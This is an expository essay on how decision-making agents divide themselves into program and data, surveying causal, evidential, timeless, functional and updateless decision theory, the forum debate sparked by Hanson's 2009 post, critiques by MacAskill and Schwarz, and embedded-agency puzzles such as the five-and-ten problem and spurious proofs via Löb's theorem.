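# How decision-making agents model themselves and others, as programs or as data

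## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that chooses between actions, ought to choose given what it believes and wants. Every such choice treats some things as up to the agent and the rest as fact. Usually the division is obvious. A driver at a junction decides which way to turn but not where the roads lead. The division stops being obvious when somebody can predict the agent, when copies of the agent exist, when the agent has forgotten where it is, or when it doubts that it will carry out its own plans. In such cases, two careful reasoners can agree on every physical detail but act differently because they disagree about how much the decision settles. Some writers on the problem borrow terms from computing, calling what the decision settles the agent's program and everything else its data.

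Nora leaves for work each morning and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. On a grey morning, she is at least deciding whether to take it that day. Perhaps she is also deciding what she does on grey mornings in general, since she will be the same person with the same reasons the next time the sky is grey. Either way, her decision does not determine the weather.

Suppose a woman's rule is to carry an umbrella when the sky is grey and leave it at home when the sky is clear. The rule is the program, the part of her that she treats as settled by her choice and as the same in every situation the problem contains. Today's sky is data, meaning something she treats as given because it varies between situations or because she can't control it. Her rule is also a policy, because it gives an action for every observation she might receive. With two skies and two actions, there are four possible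 policies. Each morning she applies the rule is an instance, one physical run of the program. If she texts the rule to her brother and he follows it in another city, each morning he does so is also an instance, as is each run of any copy or simulation of her.

In this simple case, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella makes the same choice whether she considers each morning separately or ranks whole policies. Suppose that getting soaked is a loss of 10, carrying the umbrella is a loss of 2, half of all mornings are grey, and rain follows 60% of grey skies and 10% of clear ones. Each morning, she compares a certain loss of 2 if she carries the umbrella with an expected loss of 6 under a grey sky or 1 under a clear sky if she doesn't, so she carries it only when the sky is grey. That is also the best policy, with an average loss of 1.5 per morning, compared with 2 for always carrying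 the umbrella, 3.5 for never carrying it, and 4 for carrying it only when the sky is clear.

A colleague now walks with Nora. On grey mornings he brings an umbrella to share, but only if he expects her to come without one. He has learned her rule, so he comes empty-handed. If Nora treats her rule and his knowledge of it as data, she should carry her umbrella this morning, for a loss of 2 rather than the expected loss of 6 from going without. If she treats the rule as open, she has a better option, which is to become someone who leaves her umbrella at home on grey days and to tell him so. If he then brings his, she loses nothing on grey mornings. If he doesn't believe her, he might still come empty-handed, expecting her to give in, and she could respond by giving her umbrella away. That would be a precommitment, which means fixing a later act in advance so that one cannot reconsider it.

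Standard decision theory uses this line but gives no procedure for drawing it. The usual formalisation, explained in the introductory *Decision Theory FAQ*, divides a problem into acts, states and outcomes. The agent picks the act, the world supplies the state, and the two together determine the outcome. In an example the FAQ takes from a textbook by Peterson, a homeowner considers paying $100 to insure a $100,000 house against fire. If the owner cares only about expected money and any fire would destroy the house completely, the insurance is worth buying when the chance of a fire is above one in a thousand. But the calculation can start only after someone has listed fire as a state, which already makes it data. An owner who smokes in bed affects the chance of a fire, and might want to count part of that risk under acts instead.

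### Splitting an object into program and data

The economist Robin Hanson explicitly raised the problem of where to draw this line in "What Program Are You?", a post dated 12 October in the archive of GreaterWrong (2009), a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong. He was responding to an idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky had then only sketched on the forum and set out at length the following year in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, including every other instance of that computation. Hanson objected that no physical object implements only one computation.

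He wrote this as O = ⟨P, D⟩, meaning that a physical object O is a program P running on data D. An enormous number of pairs fit any O. One can take the laws of physics as P and the present arrangement of particles and fields as D, in which case every object in the universe runs the same program. One can also treat each distinct physical state as a separate program and leave D empty. Yudkowsky's advice gives different recommendations depending on which pair is used. An agent that took the laws of physics as its program would choose as if it controlled the behaviour of all physical objects. An agent that took its exact momentary state as its program would choose as if it controlled only that state, and not even a copy that differed by a single atom. Nora's umbrella rule is somewhere between these extremes, and similar programs would also fit. Her program might be a more general habit, such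 as taking precautions when they require little effort, with the effort of carrying an umbrella as part of the data.

A commenter in the same thread proposed defining the program as everything that we control fully and can hold constant across all the situations in the problem, and the data as the rest. Both conditions are needed. The laws of physics are constant but nobody controls them, so they are data, which rules out Hanson's most extravagant split. Nora controls what she does with her umbrella on a particular morning, but her action changes with the sky, so the program contains the rule behind the act rather than the act itself.

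The commenter's model was ordinary game theory. There, the program is a complete strategy that the player memorises before the game and follows perfectly, and the data is what the player observes between the start of the game and a given decision. A problem can move things from program to data by taking them out of the player's control. For instance, a player who may forget the early moves cannot count on running a strategy that depends on them.

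The same comment uses a company as an example. Someone asking how the company should act towards its market can treat everything that determines the company's conduct as a single program, with observations of the market as its input. This no longer works once internal politics matter. A sales director who cannot rely on the finance department has to forecast its behaviour much as she forecasts her customers' behaviour, so the program now includes only her. If she also doubts her own resolve, she has to draw the line between program and data somewhere inside her own mind. The finance department could be the same in all three analyses. The commenter concluded that "program" and "data" describe how we reason about an object, not properties of the object.

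This seems to match how people set up such problems, and it gives usable answers in most of them. But it depends on a prior notion of what one "fully" controls, which was much of what Hanson was asking about. Whether the split is still arbitrary is disputed.

### Two kinds of black box

The commenter described the company in the market example as a black box. The essay *on being a black box* traces one use of the term to the management cybernetics of Stafford Beer, who modelled organisations as complex systems. To keep such a model manageable, the modeller draws a box around part of the system, shades it in, and stops considering its internal structure. The model then describes only which outputs of that part follow which inputs.

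People use input-output descriptions for both themselves and others, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Such a description can be written as a table with a column of inputs and a column of outputs. When a sales director asks what her company should charge if demand falls, the output column for her own company is blank, and she fills it in by deciding. She fills in a rival firm's column from observation. For example, the last three times her company cut its price, the rival followed within a week. She can influence what the rival does next by choosing whether to cut her price, which changes the input, but she cannot change which output follows each input.

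The distinction matters for the commenter's criterion, which ends with the remark that whatever one can fully model as a black box function is part of the program. Taken literally, this would make a perfectly predictable rival part of the director's own program, which can't be what the commenter meant. It must be the requirement of control that excludes the rival. So a black box represents one's own choice when its output is still open, but it is data when one has learned its outputs by watching, however completely one knows them.

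### Four theories of choice

Much of the disagreement between the main theories of rational choice is about what can vary when an agent supposes that it takes a particular action.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Only the physical act and its effects count as depending on the agent's choice. The agent treats the past as data, along with other people's simultaneous choices, even if those people reason exactly as it does.

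Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act it would most like to learn it had performed. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference from CDT with an invented medical case. Of people who chew gum, 90% die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum, and chewing is mildly protective. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die and 99% of non-chewers, and among non-carriers the figures are 8% and 11%. A follower of CDT treats the gene as fixed and chews. For a follower of EDT, learning that one has chewed gum is bad news because it suggests that one carries the gene, so EDT appears to recommend abstaining from something that helps. Some philosophers answer with the tickle defence. A carrier can already feel the craving that the gene produces, and once she has taken it into account, chewing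 adds no further bad news, so she chews. EDT doesn't separate what the agent controls from what is only correlated with its act. An agent evaluating an act under EDT revises its estimate of everything correlated with that act, given what it already knows.

Under timeless decision theory (TDT) and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if settling the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation is running. Yudkowsky's version of TDT adds the outputs of abstract computations to the causal diagrams that a follower of CDT might use, and represents the agent's decision as one such output. The gene in the gum case doesn't run this computation, so the agent treats the gene as fixed and chews. A copy of the agent does run it, so the agent should expect the copy's act to match its own. The same reasoning covers Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor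 has filled a box or left it empty according to its forecast of the agent's choice. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend FDT on the grounds, as the critical review *On Functional Decision Theory* summarises them, that one should judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. The reviewer rejects this inference from success to rationality, and holds that some situations leave irrational people richer.

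Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes a step further. An agent that follows it chooses by how its program's output affects all the worlds it cares about, and does not first discard the worlds that its observations rule out. The original statement is by Wei Dai, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He imagines an agent with source code S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. If it returns Y, then every program that calls S on input X receives Y. So does any program that calls a different piece of code which always gives the same outputs as S. Wei Dai treats the physical universe as one such program and, since the agent may not know which program it lives in, lets it care about a list of them, P₁, P₂ and so on. Writing E₁, E₂ and so on for the complete histories of how those programs run, the agent returns the output Y that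 maximises

Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) · U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩)

where the sum runs over all combinations of histories, P_Y is the probability of a combination on the supposition that S returns Y on input X, and U is how much the agent values it. Where P_Y comes from is an open problem by Wei Dai's own account; he assigns the job to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" module. The line between program and data, meanwhile, is part of the set-up, with S on one side and X on the other.

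An agent that refuses to discard worlds can usually still learn. In one of Wei Dai's examples, the agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. If it looks for the best output for every possible history of draws, it gives a probability of 1/2 that the first ball is red and 4/9 that the next is red after a red, the same as ordinary updating. The same holds for Nora's umbrella decision in the version without the colleague. The two methods differ only where what happens in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another. The original version of the theory, UDT1, picks an output for the input the agent has received, while a 2010 revision, UDT1.1, picks a whole policy at once.

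### The prisoner's dilemma, and two meanings of self-control

Several of these theories part ways over the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. One set of payoffs will serve for every version of the game from here on, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

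Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so it is better in either case. Yet two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If they took turns exploiting each other, they would average 2.5 each, which is still less than 3. A player who reasons this way treats the other's move as data. A player who had reason to think that one program produced both moves would compare only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and would cooperate.

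Whether a player may think so is a question about self-control in an unusual sense, namely how much of the world one's own choice settles. In everyday speech self-control means willpower, the capacity to do tomorrow what one resolved to do today. Procrastination and repeated temptation connect the two meanings. Yudkowsky imagines humans who, surrounded by chocolate-chip cookies, have evolved the ability to make resolutions that carry through automatically, with no chance of reconsideration. For them a diet is a single choice, and next week's meals are part of the program. Someone without that ability who plans the same diet has to forecast how she is likely to behave when the cookies arrive, because she doesn't fully control her later behavior when she makes the plan.

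## Whether there is a fact about which program something runs

Hanson's formula O = ⟨P, D⟩ fits the same calculator in many ways. Suppose a grey pocket calculator displays 6 when someone presses 3 + 3. Almost anyone would expect a black one of a different make to display 6 for the same keys, because both add. On this description, P is addition and D is the two numbers. But P could also be arithmetic in general, with the plus sign as part of D. P could be the wiring of the grey calculator's make, in which case the black one runs a different program. Or P could be the single sum 3 + 3, with nothing left for D.

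Where we draw the line between program and data hardly matters for predicting what a calculator will display, but it matters a great deal to someone who follows Yudkowsky's advice and chooses as though she controlled every instance of her own program. Suppose she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. If her program is her exact physical state, with no data, the stranger doesn't run it, so she treats his move as given and defects. If her program is the laws of physics, the stranger runs it too, and so does a coin that somebody tosses to decide his move. She would then have to choose as if her decision settled how the coin landed. It also isn't clear which way she should suppose it landed, since the same laws give different results for different arrangements of particles.

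### One formula, many descriptions

Yudkowsky answered Hanson in the 2009 thread that an agent doesn't need to identify its program in this sense. TDT assumes that the agent decides by evaluating one particular formula, and "this computation" refers to that formula rather than to the agent's whole brain. The agent takes the action A that maximises

Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

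where the sum runs over possible outcomes O, U(O) is how much the agent values an outcome, and the boxed arrow stands for "if this were so, that would be so". The formula refers to itself. Which action it yields is a mathematical fact that the agent doesn't yet know, much as someone who has typed in a long sum doesn't yet know the total. The agent supposes each possible answer in turn and works out what else would be true.

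Yudkowsky explained this with two calculators, one grey and one black. A man who knows the grey calculator's wiring diagram types 3 + 3 into it and sees a 6. He can take this to show that 3 + 3 = 6, that this kind of circuit displays a 6 for those keys, that 3 + 3 is even, or that 2 × 3 = 6. At first, he learns something different about the black calculator from each reading. From the evenness of the sum he learns only that the black one will display an even number, and from the fact about the circuit he may learn nothing. But the readings don't contradict each other. If he concluded both that the black calculator would display 6 and that it would display 7, he would have made a mistake in his reasoning, and choosing a better description wouldn't fix it.

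On this view, the idea that similar computations have the same output is shorthand for ordinary logical inference. Mathematicians knew that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true, and they didn't need to show that the two statements were in some sense the same. Yudkowsky conceded that an agent will do worse if it overlooks a connection between itself and another system, though it needn't contradict itself.

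He also had an answer to the extreme case in which an agent controls the laws of physics. When an agent supposes that it takes some action, those laws could seem to change only if it already knew that they ruled the action out. It would then know that the formula doesn't yield that action, and would have stopped considering it. As long as every option looks compatible with physics, supposing one of them shouldn't tell the agent anything about physics.

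This reply works well for a calculator whose display one has read, because true descriptions of a single event can't conflict, and neither can sound conclusions drawn from them. Deciding is different, because the agent has to suppose outputs that the formula doesn't in fact yield. Suppose the grey calculator had displayed 7 for the sum of 3 and 3. If the sum itself were different, the black one would display 7 too. If the grey one's wiring were different, others of the same make might display 7, but the black one would still display 6. If a speck of dust had shorted the grey display, every other calculator would still display 6. So descriptions that all fit the real 6 lead to different conclusions about the imagined 7. We can't use arithmetic to choose between these suppositions, because one of them is that arithmetic is different.

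Yudkowsky himself raised a closely related difficulty. An agent that watches a duplicate of its own decision mechanism choose A₂ over A₁ can infer that A₂ had the higher expected utility. An agent that supposes its own mechanism chooses A₂ must not infer this, because that would assume the answer it is trying to work out. But it should still infer that its duplicates choose A₂. He sketched two possible solutions, which were to keep deductions about physical mechanisms separate from deductions about the agent's reasons, or to give logical facts something like a causal order, so that supposing an output doesn't change the reasons for it.

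Yudkowsky also left open a problem closer to Hanson's. A real agent may only be able to approximate the formula, and the approximation may give a different answer. He didn't know whether "this computation" should then mean the approximation or the formula. So there are still at least two candidates for the program such an agent runs.

### Taking the split as given

Wei Dai proposed that TDT and UDT could take the split between program and data from outside the theory until somebody solved the problem of how to draw it. EDT already takes a prior (the probabilities an agent starts with) and a utility function this way, and CDT takes causal relationships as well. He thought most problems have an intuitively obvious split, even if nobody can state the rule behind it. Hanson replied that the split rarely seemed obvious to him, and asked what part of him was program and whether there were any constraints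 on the answer.

One participant offered two constraints. Behaviour is data if a crash-test dummy in the person's place would behave the same way. Someone pushed off a cliff, for example, doesn't decide to accelerate. Behaviour is program if the person writes down a plan and then carries it out under their own muscle power. These are sensible outer limits, but much of what people do lies between them. Flinching at a loud noise is one example, since a dummy wouldn't flinch and nobody plans to. Nora's umbrella habit is another, if she has never put it into words.

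Defenders of the comparison with priors pointed out that Bayesian reasoning works for anyone who has a prior, even if she can't say where priors should come from. A critic thought this let people stop too soon. A Bayesian could dismiss game theory by telling each player to do whatever is best given her prior over the opponent's moves, and someone satisfied with that advice would never have looked for Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing only her own.

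The analogy is also weaker than it looks, because evidence can resolve differences between priors. Two people who start with different but open-minded priors about a bent coin will usually come to agree if they watch enough tosses. Evidence can't settle the difference between two agents that split themselves differently, because both splits fit the same physical object and everything it does.

Some participants expected less trouble for a designed agent, because its designer decides what is code and what is input, and the agent can start from there. An objector replied that many programming languages don't separate code from data, and that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, has to read that program as input. Even so, a designer's specification probably narrows the choice a good deal, and people have no such specification for themselves.

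Yudkowsky still doubted that the choice mattered. He asked for a specific case in which it made a difference which computation an agent viewed itself as running, provided that the agent could draw any mathematical inference it liked. Wei Dai's example was a prisoner's dilemma between players whose programs aren't identical. Player A cooperates if she views herself as controlling both computations, and defects if she views herself as controlling only her own. Yudkowsky replied that an onlooker who partly knew two agents' source code, and then learned what one of them did, would face the same difficulty in working out what this showed about the other. That is a problem about reasoning under mathematical uncertainty, and it would exist even without TDT.

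Wei Dai agreed that a general theory of such reasoning would make Hanson's question unnecessary. Comparing a cheap calculator with an expensive one suggests why. They agree on 3 + 3, but for 1 ÷ 3 × 3 the cheap one may display 0.9999999 because it has dropped the later digits, while the expensive one keeps some of them and displays 1. It is more useful to ask, for each calculation, what we can infer about one display from the other, and there is little point in asking whether the calculators run the same program. But the onlooker has seen an output and player A has only supposed one, so she still needs to know which facts her supposition changes.

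UDT has a rule for part of this. In Wei Dai's first statement of the theory, supposing that the agent's code S returns Y means supposing that any other code that always matches S returns Y too. Say that S plays a prisoner's dilemma against a differently written equivalent, S′, and both defect and get 1. Under the rule, if S had cooperated, S′ would have too, and the agent would have gotten 3. If someone instead describes the world with S′ fixed as a defector, cooperating would have gotten the agent 0. Both descriptions are correct about what happens and differ only about what would have happened. Decision theories are meant to work out the consequences of acts not taken, so the problem isn't underspecified just because it leaves them out. The rule also covers only exact equivalence. If S′ differs from S on one input in a million, the agent has to rely on what Wei Dai calls "mathematical intuition",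 which he leaves unspecified.

### Whether causal decision theory has the same problem

Others in the thread argued that Hanson's complaint applied to every decision theory. Hanson had said that a theory of how people behave might rest on whatever identity they assign themselves, but a theory of how they ought to choose needs an account of which identity they ought to assign. One participant replied that CDT needs such an account too. A follower of CDT in the prisoner's dilemma takes her options to be cooperating and defecting. If she identified with both players, her options would be the four pairs of moves, and she would pick her own defection together with the other player's cooperation, for a payoff of 5. She doesn't do this because she has already decided whose moves are hers. The participant asked why Hanson was puzzled about this under TDT and not under CDT.

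Another participant thought no such account was necessary, since an agent that started with a different split would be a different agent, and different agents decide differently. This view is consistent, but someone who doesn't know which of the two agents she is can't use it to decide what to do.

The prisoner's dilemma example shows that CDT has the problem too, but CDT seems better placed to solve it, because experience can correct a mistake about causal control. A player who believes that she moves the other player's hand can test that belief. Abram Demski, a researcher sympathetic to UDT, has questioned even this advantage. A robot that plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself will see the simulation make the same move as it does every time. The robot might find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation directly than to discover that the two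 run on separate computers with no causal link between them. Ordinary causal experiments, applied naively, could therefore lead it to infer the kind of dependence that TDT requires, though Demski regards that as an unprincipled accident and not a foundation for the theory.

### Calculators with opposite signs

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) raises a similar objection to FDT, which treats a correlation between an agent and something else differently depending on whether both run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign whenever the ordinary one doesn't, and omits it whenever the ordinary one does. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then outputs its negative, so the two run different algorithms. If people in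 the foreign country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which it is, because there are just two physical processes whose outputs we can interpret either way.

He applies this to Newcomb's problem. Even if the predictor simulates the agent, whether the predictor has run the agent's algorithm depends on how one interprets the simulation's outputs. FDT would recommend taking one box on one interpretation and two boxes on another, and the choice of interpretation is arbitrary.

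FDT's defenders can reply that they don't need the two algorithms to be the same under every description. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term subjunctive dependence for the link between systems that compute the same function. The essay *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* illustrates it with someone who predicts that a calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42. The person and the calculator both depend on the addition function. The foreign calculator would display −76, and anyone who knew its notation could read off the ordinary answer. If the sum were 77, both displays would change. The dependence is the same whether we call this one algorithm in two notations or two algorithms that have addition in common. Likewise, relabelling the outputs of the predictor's simulation doesn't change how much money is in each box.

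So the signs by themselves don't seem to make FDT indeterminate. MacAskill expects a reply like this, and says that the same problem would affect any account of similar algorithms or of subjunctive dependence. His argument for this is stronger than the calculator example. Most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones. Since many mappings are possible, a single process may run many algorithms at once. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm step for step. To suppose that it decides differently, the agent would then have to suppose that the economy is different too, and it would be weighing changes that have nothing to do with its choice.

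### Rocks, walls and causal constraints

Philosophers of mind had argued about such mappings well before the 2009 thread. In the 1980s Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, which is any machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. For example, a program might only switch between "on" and "off". Over four seconds a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, since heat and passing air keep disturbing it. If we label its states in seconds one and three "on", and those in seconds two and four "off", the rock has run the program. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him contained some pattern of molecular movement with the same structure as a word processor.

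David Chalmers answered in the 1990s that a labelling must also be right about what the system would have done in other circumstances. If someone had pressed 3 + 4, the grey calculator would have displayed 7, but the labels on the rock cover only one stretch of history and have no entry for 3 + 4. Chalmers also required that when a program's state has several parts, distinct parts of the physical system correspond to them and affect each other in the right way. For example, some part of an adding circuit has to hold the digit carried from one column to the next. He conceded that simple programs without inputs are still easy to implement, since any object containing a suitable clock and dial would implement them.

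These constraints remove one part of Hanson's worry, that anything can run everything. They also make it much less likely that MacAskill's economy would run the agent's algorithm by coincidence, because it would have to respond as the algorithm does across a whole range of inputs, including ones that never occur. But the grey calculator meets the constraints as an adder, as a device for arithmetic, as a particular circuit and as a collection of particles obeying physical law, so it really does implement all of these. Chalmers could accept that, since he wanted to know whether a system implements a given computation. Hanson wanted to know which of the computations it implements an agent should choose for, and causal structure doesn't determine that. His other extreme, a program with no data, also resembles the programs without inputs that Chalmers found easy to implement. The commenter's criterion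 of full control and constancy would narrow the candidates, but it assumes that one already knows what one controls.

### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Under FDT, the agent supposes that a mathematical function gives a different answer from the one it actually gives. This is called a logical counterfactual. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that anyone has a good model of such suppositions. Mathematicians who reason from a false assumption accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the predictor's box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. An agent that made the supposition while staying certain of basic arithmetic would be certain of statements that can't all be true,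 so its beliefs would break the rules of probability.

He also worries that if FDT gave a different answer in one problem, its answers to other problems might change too. An agent might then choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another. This is close to Hanson's question, except that the program is now FDT itself.

Schwarz shows what can go wrong with a program that large. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so FDT tells him to have children. A man who followed CDT in his position would stay childless and have a much better life.

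Schwarz asks why the supposition shouldn't instead be "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". There are possible agents who choose A, so this doesn't require supposing a mathematical falsehood. For the calculators, it means supposing that the grey calculator is of a kind that displays 7, as a faulty one might, rather than that 3 + 3 is 7. In the family case, the man can suppose that he is the kind of person who stays childless without supposing anything different about his father.

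The proposal avoids impossible suppositions, but much of the old question remains in deciding what counts as the man's "kind". If he thinks his kind includes everyone in his family who reasons as he does, his father's choice again matters to his decision. If he means only himself, his choice doesn't bind a copy of him any more than it bound his father, and he may lose the reason to cooperate with the copy that FDT was meant to supply. Schwarz wouldn't mind that, since he thinks an agent should defect against its copy unless it cares what happens to the copy. The proposal does have the advantage that evidence can help answer the question, since one can investigate, for example, whether two calculators came from the same faulty batch.

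MacAskill calls FDT a promissory note until someone defines its counterfactuals. In his comments on a draft of the critique, Demski agreed that this problem is serious enough to look damning if another approach could avoid it, but he doesn't think any can. CDT takes the causal structure of a problem as given, and if physics is ultimately mathematics, supposing a different physical event means supposing a different mathematical fact. EDT has trouble when an agent can prove what it will do. Researchers have made some progress on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements without requiring certainty about everything they entail, which partly answers the worry about the rules of probability. But Demski said that this work had so far produced something closer to EDT than to the counterfactuals FDT needs.

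Levinstein and Soares (2020), who defend FDT, say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full specification of the theory will require a non-trivial account of logical counterfactuals and of "algorithmic similarity". Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, starts from the lack of a satisfactory account of impossible suppositions, and notes that FDT's defenders admit this lack in their papers. An account of algorithmic similarity would also have to specify when two different physical systems are alike enough for one decision to determine what both do, which is most of what Hanson was asking in 2009.

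## An agent that can read its own source code

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. It should take the $10. But if it can read its own source code and reason well enough about it, it may be able to work out in advance which bill it will take. To compare the bills, it then has to ask what would happen if it took the other one. This is a logical counterfactual, like the ones FDT needs. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call this the five-and-ten problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they act on. They show that an agent with apparently sensible code can end up taking the $5.

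### A world without a control variable

A textbook control problem gives the outcome as a function of the agent's action. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a video game, where the player sits outside the game and the game turns button presses into pictures. An agent inside the world has no such function, because its action is part of the world and it only ever takes one action.

Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) describes such an agent, building on a model by Vladimir Slepnev. The world is a program, world(), which takes no input and returns the agent's payoff. It runs another program, agent(), which also takes no input. In the case of the two bills, world() returns 5 or 10 depending on which bill agent() picks. We could replace the call to agent() with the code of agent(), which would give us one long program whose code fixes what it returns, just as 3 + 3 fixes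 6. So the place where world() calls agent() is not a control variable.

Nesov thinks that marking a control variable can even do harm. Another part of the world might run a differently written program that always gives the same output as agent(), as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. If the person who set up the problem marked only the agent's own act as variable, the agent would treat the other program's output as data, though the two outputs can't differ. Nesov therefore has the agent work out from the code what depends on its output. The agent still has to know that agent() is its own code, so he hasn't removed Hanson's question entirely.

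It may seem odd to say that an agent controls a program whose output is already fixed. Nesov's answer is that the agent usually can't work out that output in advance, but there is one kind of statement whose truth it can settle. If it returns 10, then "agent() = 10" is true. So it looks for a proof of a pair of conditionals such as this one:

*If agent() = 10, then world() = 10, and if agent() = 5, then world() = 5.*

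Once it has the proof, it returns 10. Nesov calls such a pair a moral argument for the action. The agent looks for proofs instead of running world(), because world() would run agent(), which would run world() again, and so on forever. Slepnev had already written an algorithm that finds the proofs it needs in a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

These conditionals use "if" as mathematicians do, so each is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. A conditional is therefore true whenever its first half is false. The agent takes only one bill, so at least one conditional in the pair is true just because its first half is false. Nesov accepts that. The conditional about the bill the agent does take has a true first half, and by taking that bill the agent determines what it gets. This works as long as the agent finds the sensible pair.

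### How the agent ends up with $5

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that spends a long time searching for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one payoff, taking the $10 leads to another, and the first payoff is larger. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10 by default. One would expect it to find nothing and take the $10. But the following statement, which we can call P, turns out to have a proof:

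*If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.*

The proof depends on Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can do ordinary arithmetic and reason about their own proofs. By the theorem, if such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. So the system can prove that conditional only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because the conditional just means that a proof of P would be reliable, and we might expect the system to be able to prove that for every statement.

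For the P in this problem, the system can prove the conditional as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P, and the agent searches long enough to find it.
2. According to P, the $5 pays more, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, since world() returns the value of whichever bill it takes. The first half of P is therefore true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. The statement "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" is therefore true, because its first half is false.
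5. Both halves of P are true. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.

By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P. An agent that searches long enough will find it and take the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. It takes the $5 and gets $5, and the conditional about the $10 is logically true because the agent doesn't take the $10. Its mistake is using that conditional to predict what it would have got if it had. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. A longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the proof, and the agent can't learn from experience what taking the $10 would get it, because it never does so.

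A spurious proof can mislead even an agent that treats the two bills alike. The original agent's code may seem rigged, since it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. A fairer agent would accept any proof that compares the two bills, and would look at short proofs first. That agent takes the $10, because the sensible pair of conditionals has a very short proof. But if somebody rewrote world() as a long, convoluted program with the same payoffs, the sensible proof would have to cover all the new code. The spurious proof can skip most of it, so the agent may find that one first.

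Agents that use probabilities have a related problem. An EDT agent calculates an act's expected payoff by dividing by the probability that it performs the act. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is zero, so the expected payoff of taking the $10 is undefined.

A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer may be bad. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning and can expect other things to go badly too. If it goes left only for that reason, it has learned nothing about the paths. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a version in which the agent would take the best action only if it were damaged. Given that it takes that action, it would pay a significant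 sum to have itself reset, and this cost may make a worse action look better.

### Keeping one's own output open

Nesov explains why these difficulties needn't arise if the agent can't rule out any of its options by proof. Suppose the agent could prove both that taking the $10 pays $10 and that taking it pays $0. Both can't happen, so the agent could also prove that it doesn't take the $10. An agent that can't prove this about any of its options will therefore never prove conflicting consequences of the same option. Each option then looks like a consistent possible world, even though only one of them is possible.

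A participant in the discussion of Nesov's post described a rule, often called the chicken rule, meant to keep the agent from proving in advance what it will do. The agent first looks for a proof that it won't perform some action, and if it finds one, it performs that action. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can easily prove that taking the $10 pays $10. If P had a proof too, the agent could combine the two proofs to prove that it doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only true statements, P has no proof, the rule is never triggered, and the agent takes the $10.

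Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that gets the same protection without a separate rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy that provably leads to each one, and adopts the first policy it finds. With the two bills, it starts with getting $10. If it first considers the policy of taking the $5, a proof that it doesn't take the $5 would also show, vacuously, that taking the $5 leads to $10. The agent would then take the $5, which contradicts the proof. So if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof. The agent moves on to the policy of taking the $10, proves that this leads to $10, and takes it.

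The procedure protects only the agent that runs it. Soares and Fallenstein apply it to a program that always outputs "Low", in a problem where High is worth 3, Med is worth 2 and Low is worth 1. One can easily prove that this program never outputs Med, so the statement "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3" is also provable, and the procedure may pick Med as the program's best policy. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. The procedure works when the output is not yet given and the agent determines it by deciding. It doesn't explain in general what would happen if a program with a known output had given a different one.

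An agent that follows the chicken rule also can't prove in advance what it will do, which is a problem if it wants to plan around its own later actions. The rule could be dangerous if the agent's proof system had a flaw, because a mistaken proof that the agent won't do something terrible would make the agent do it. No one could run the version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein describe, because it needs a device that can tell whether a proof exists, however long the search would take. This version also finds the best policy only when the payoff is provable, which excludes many problems involving chance.

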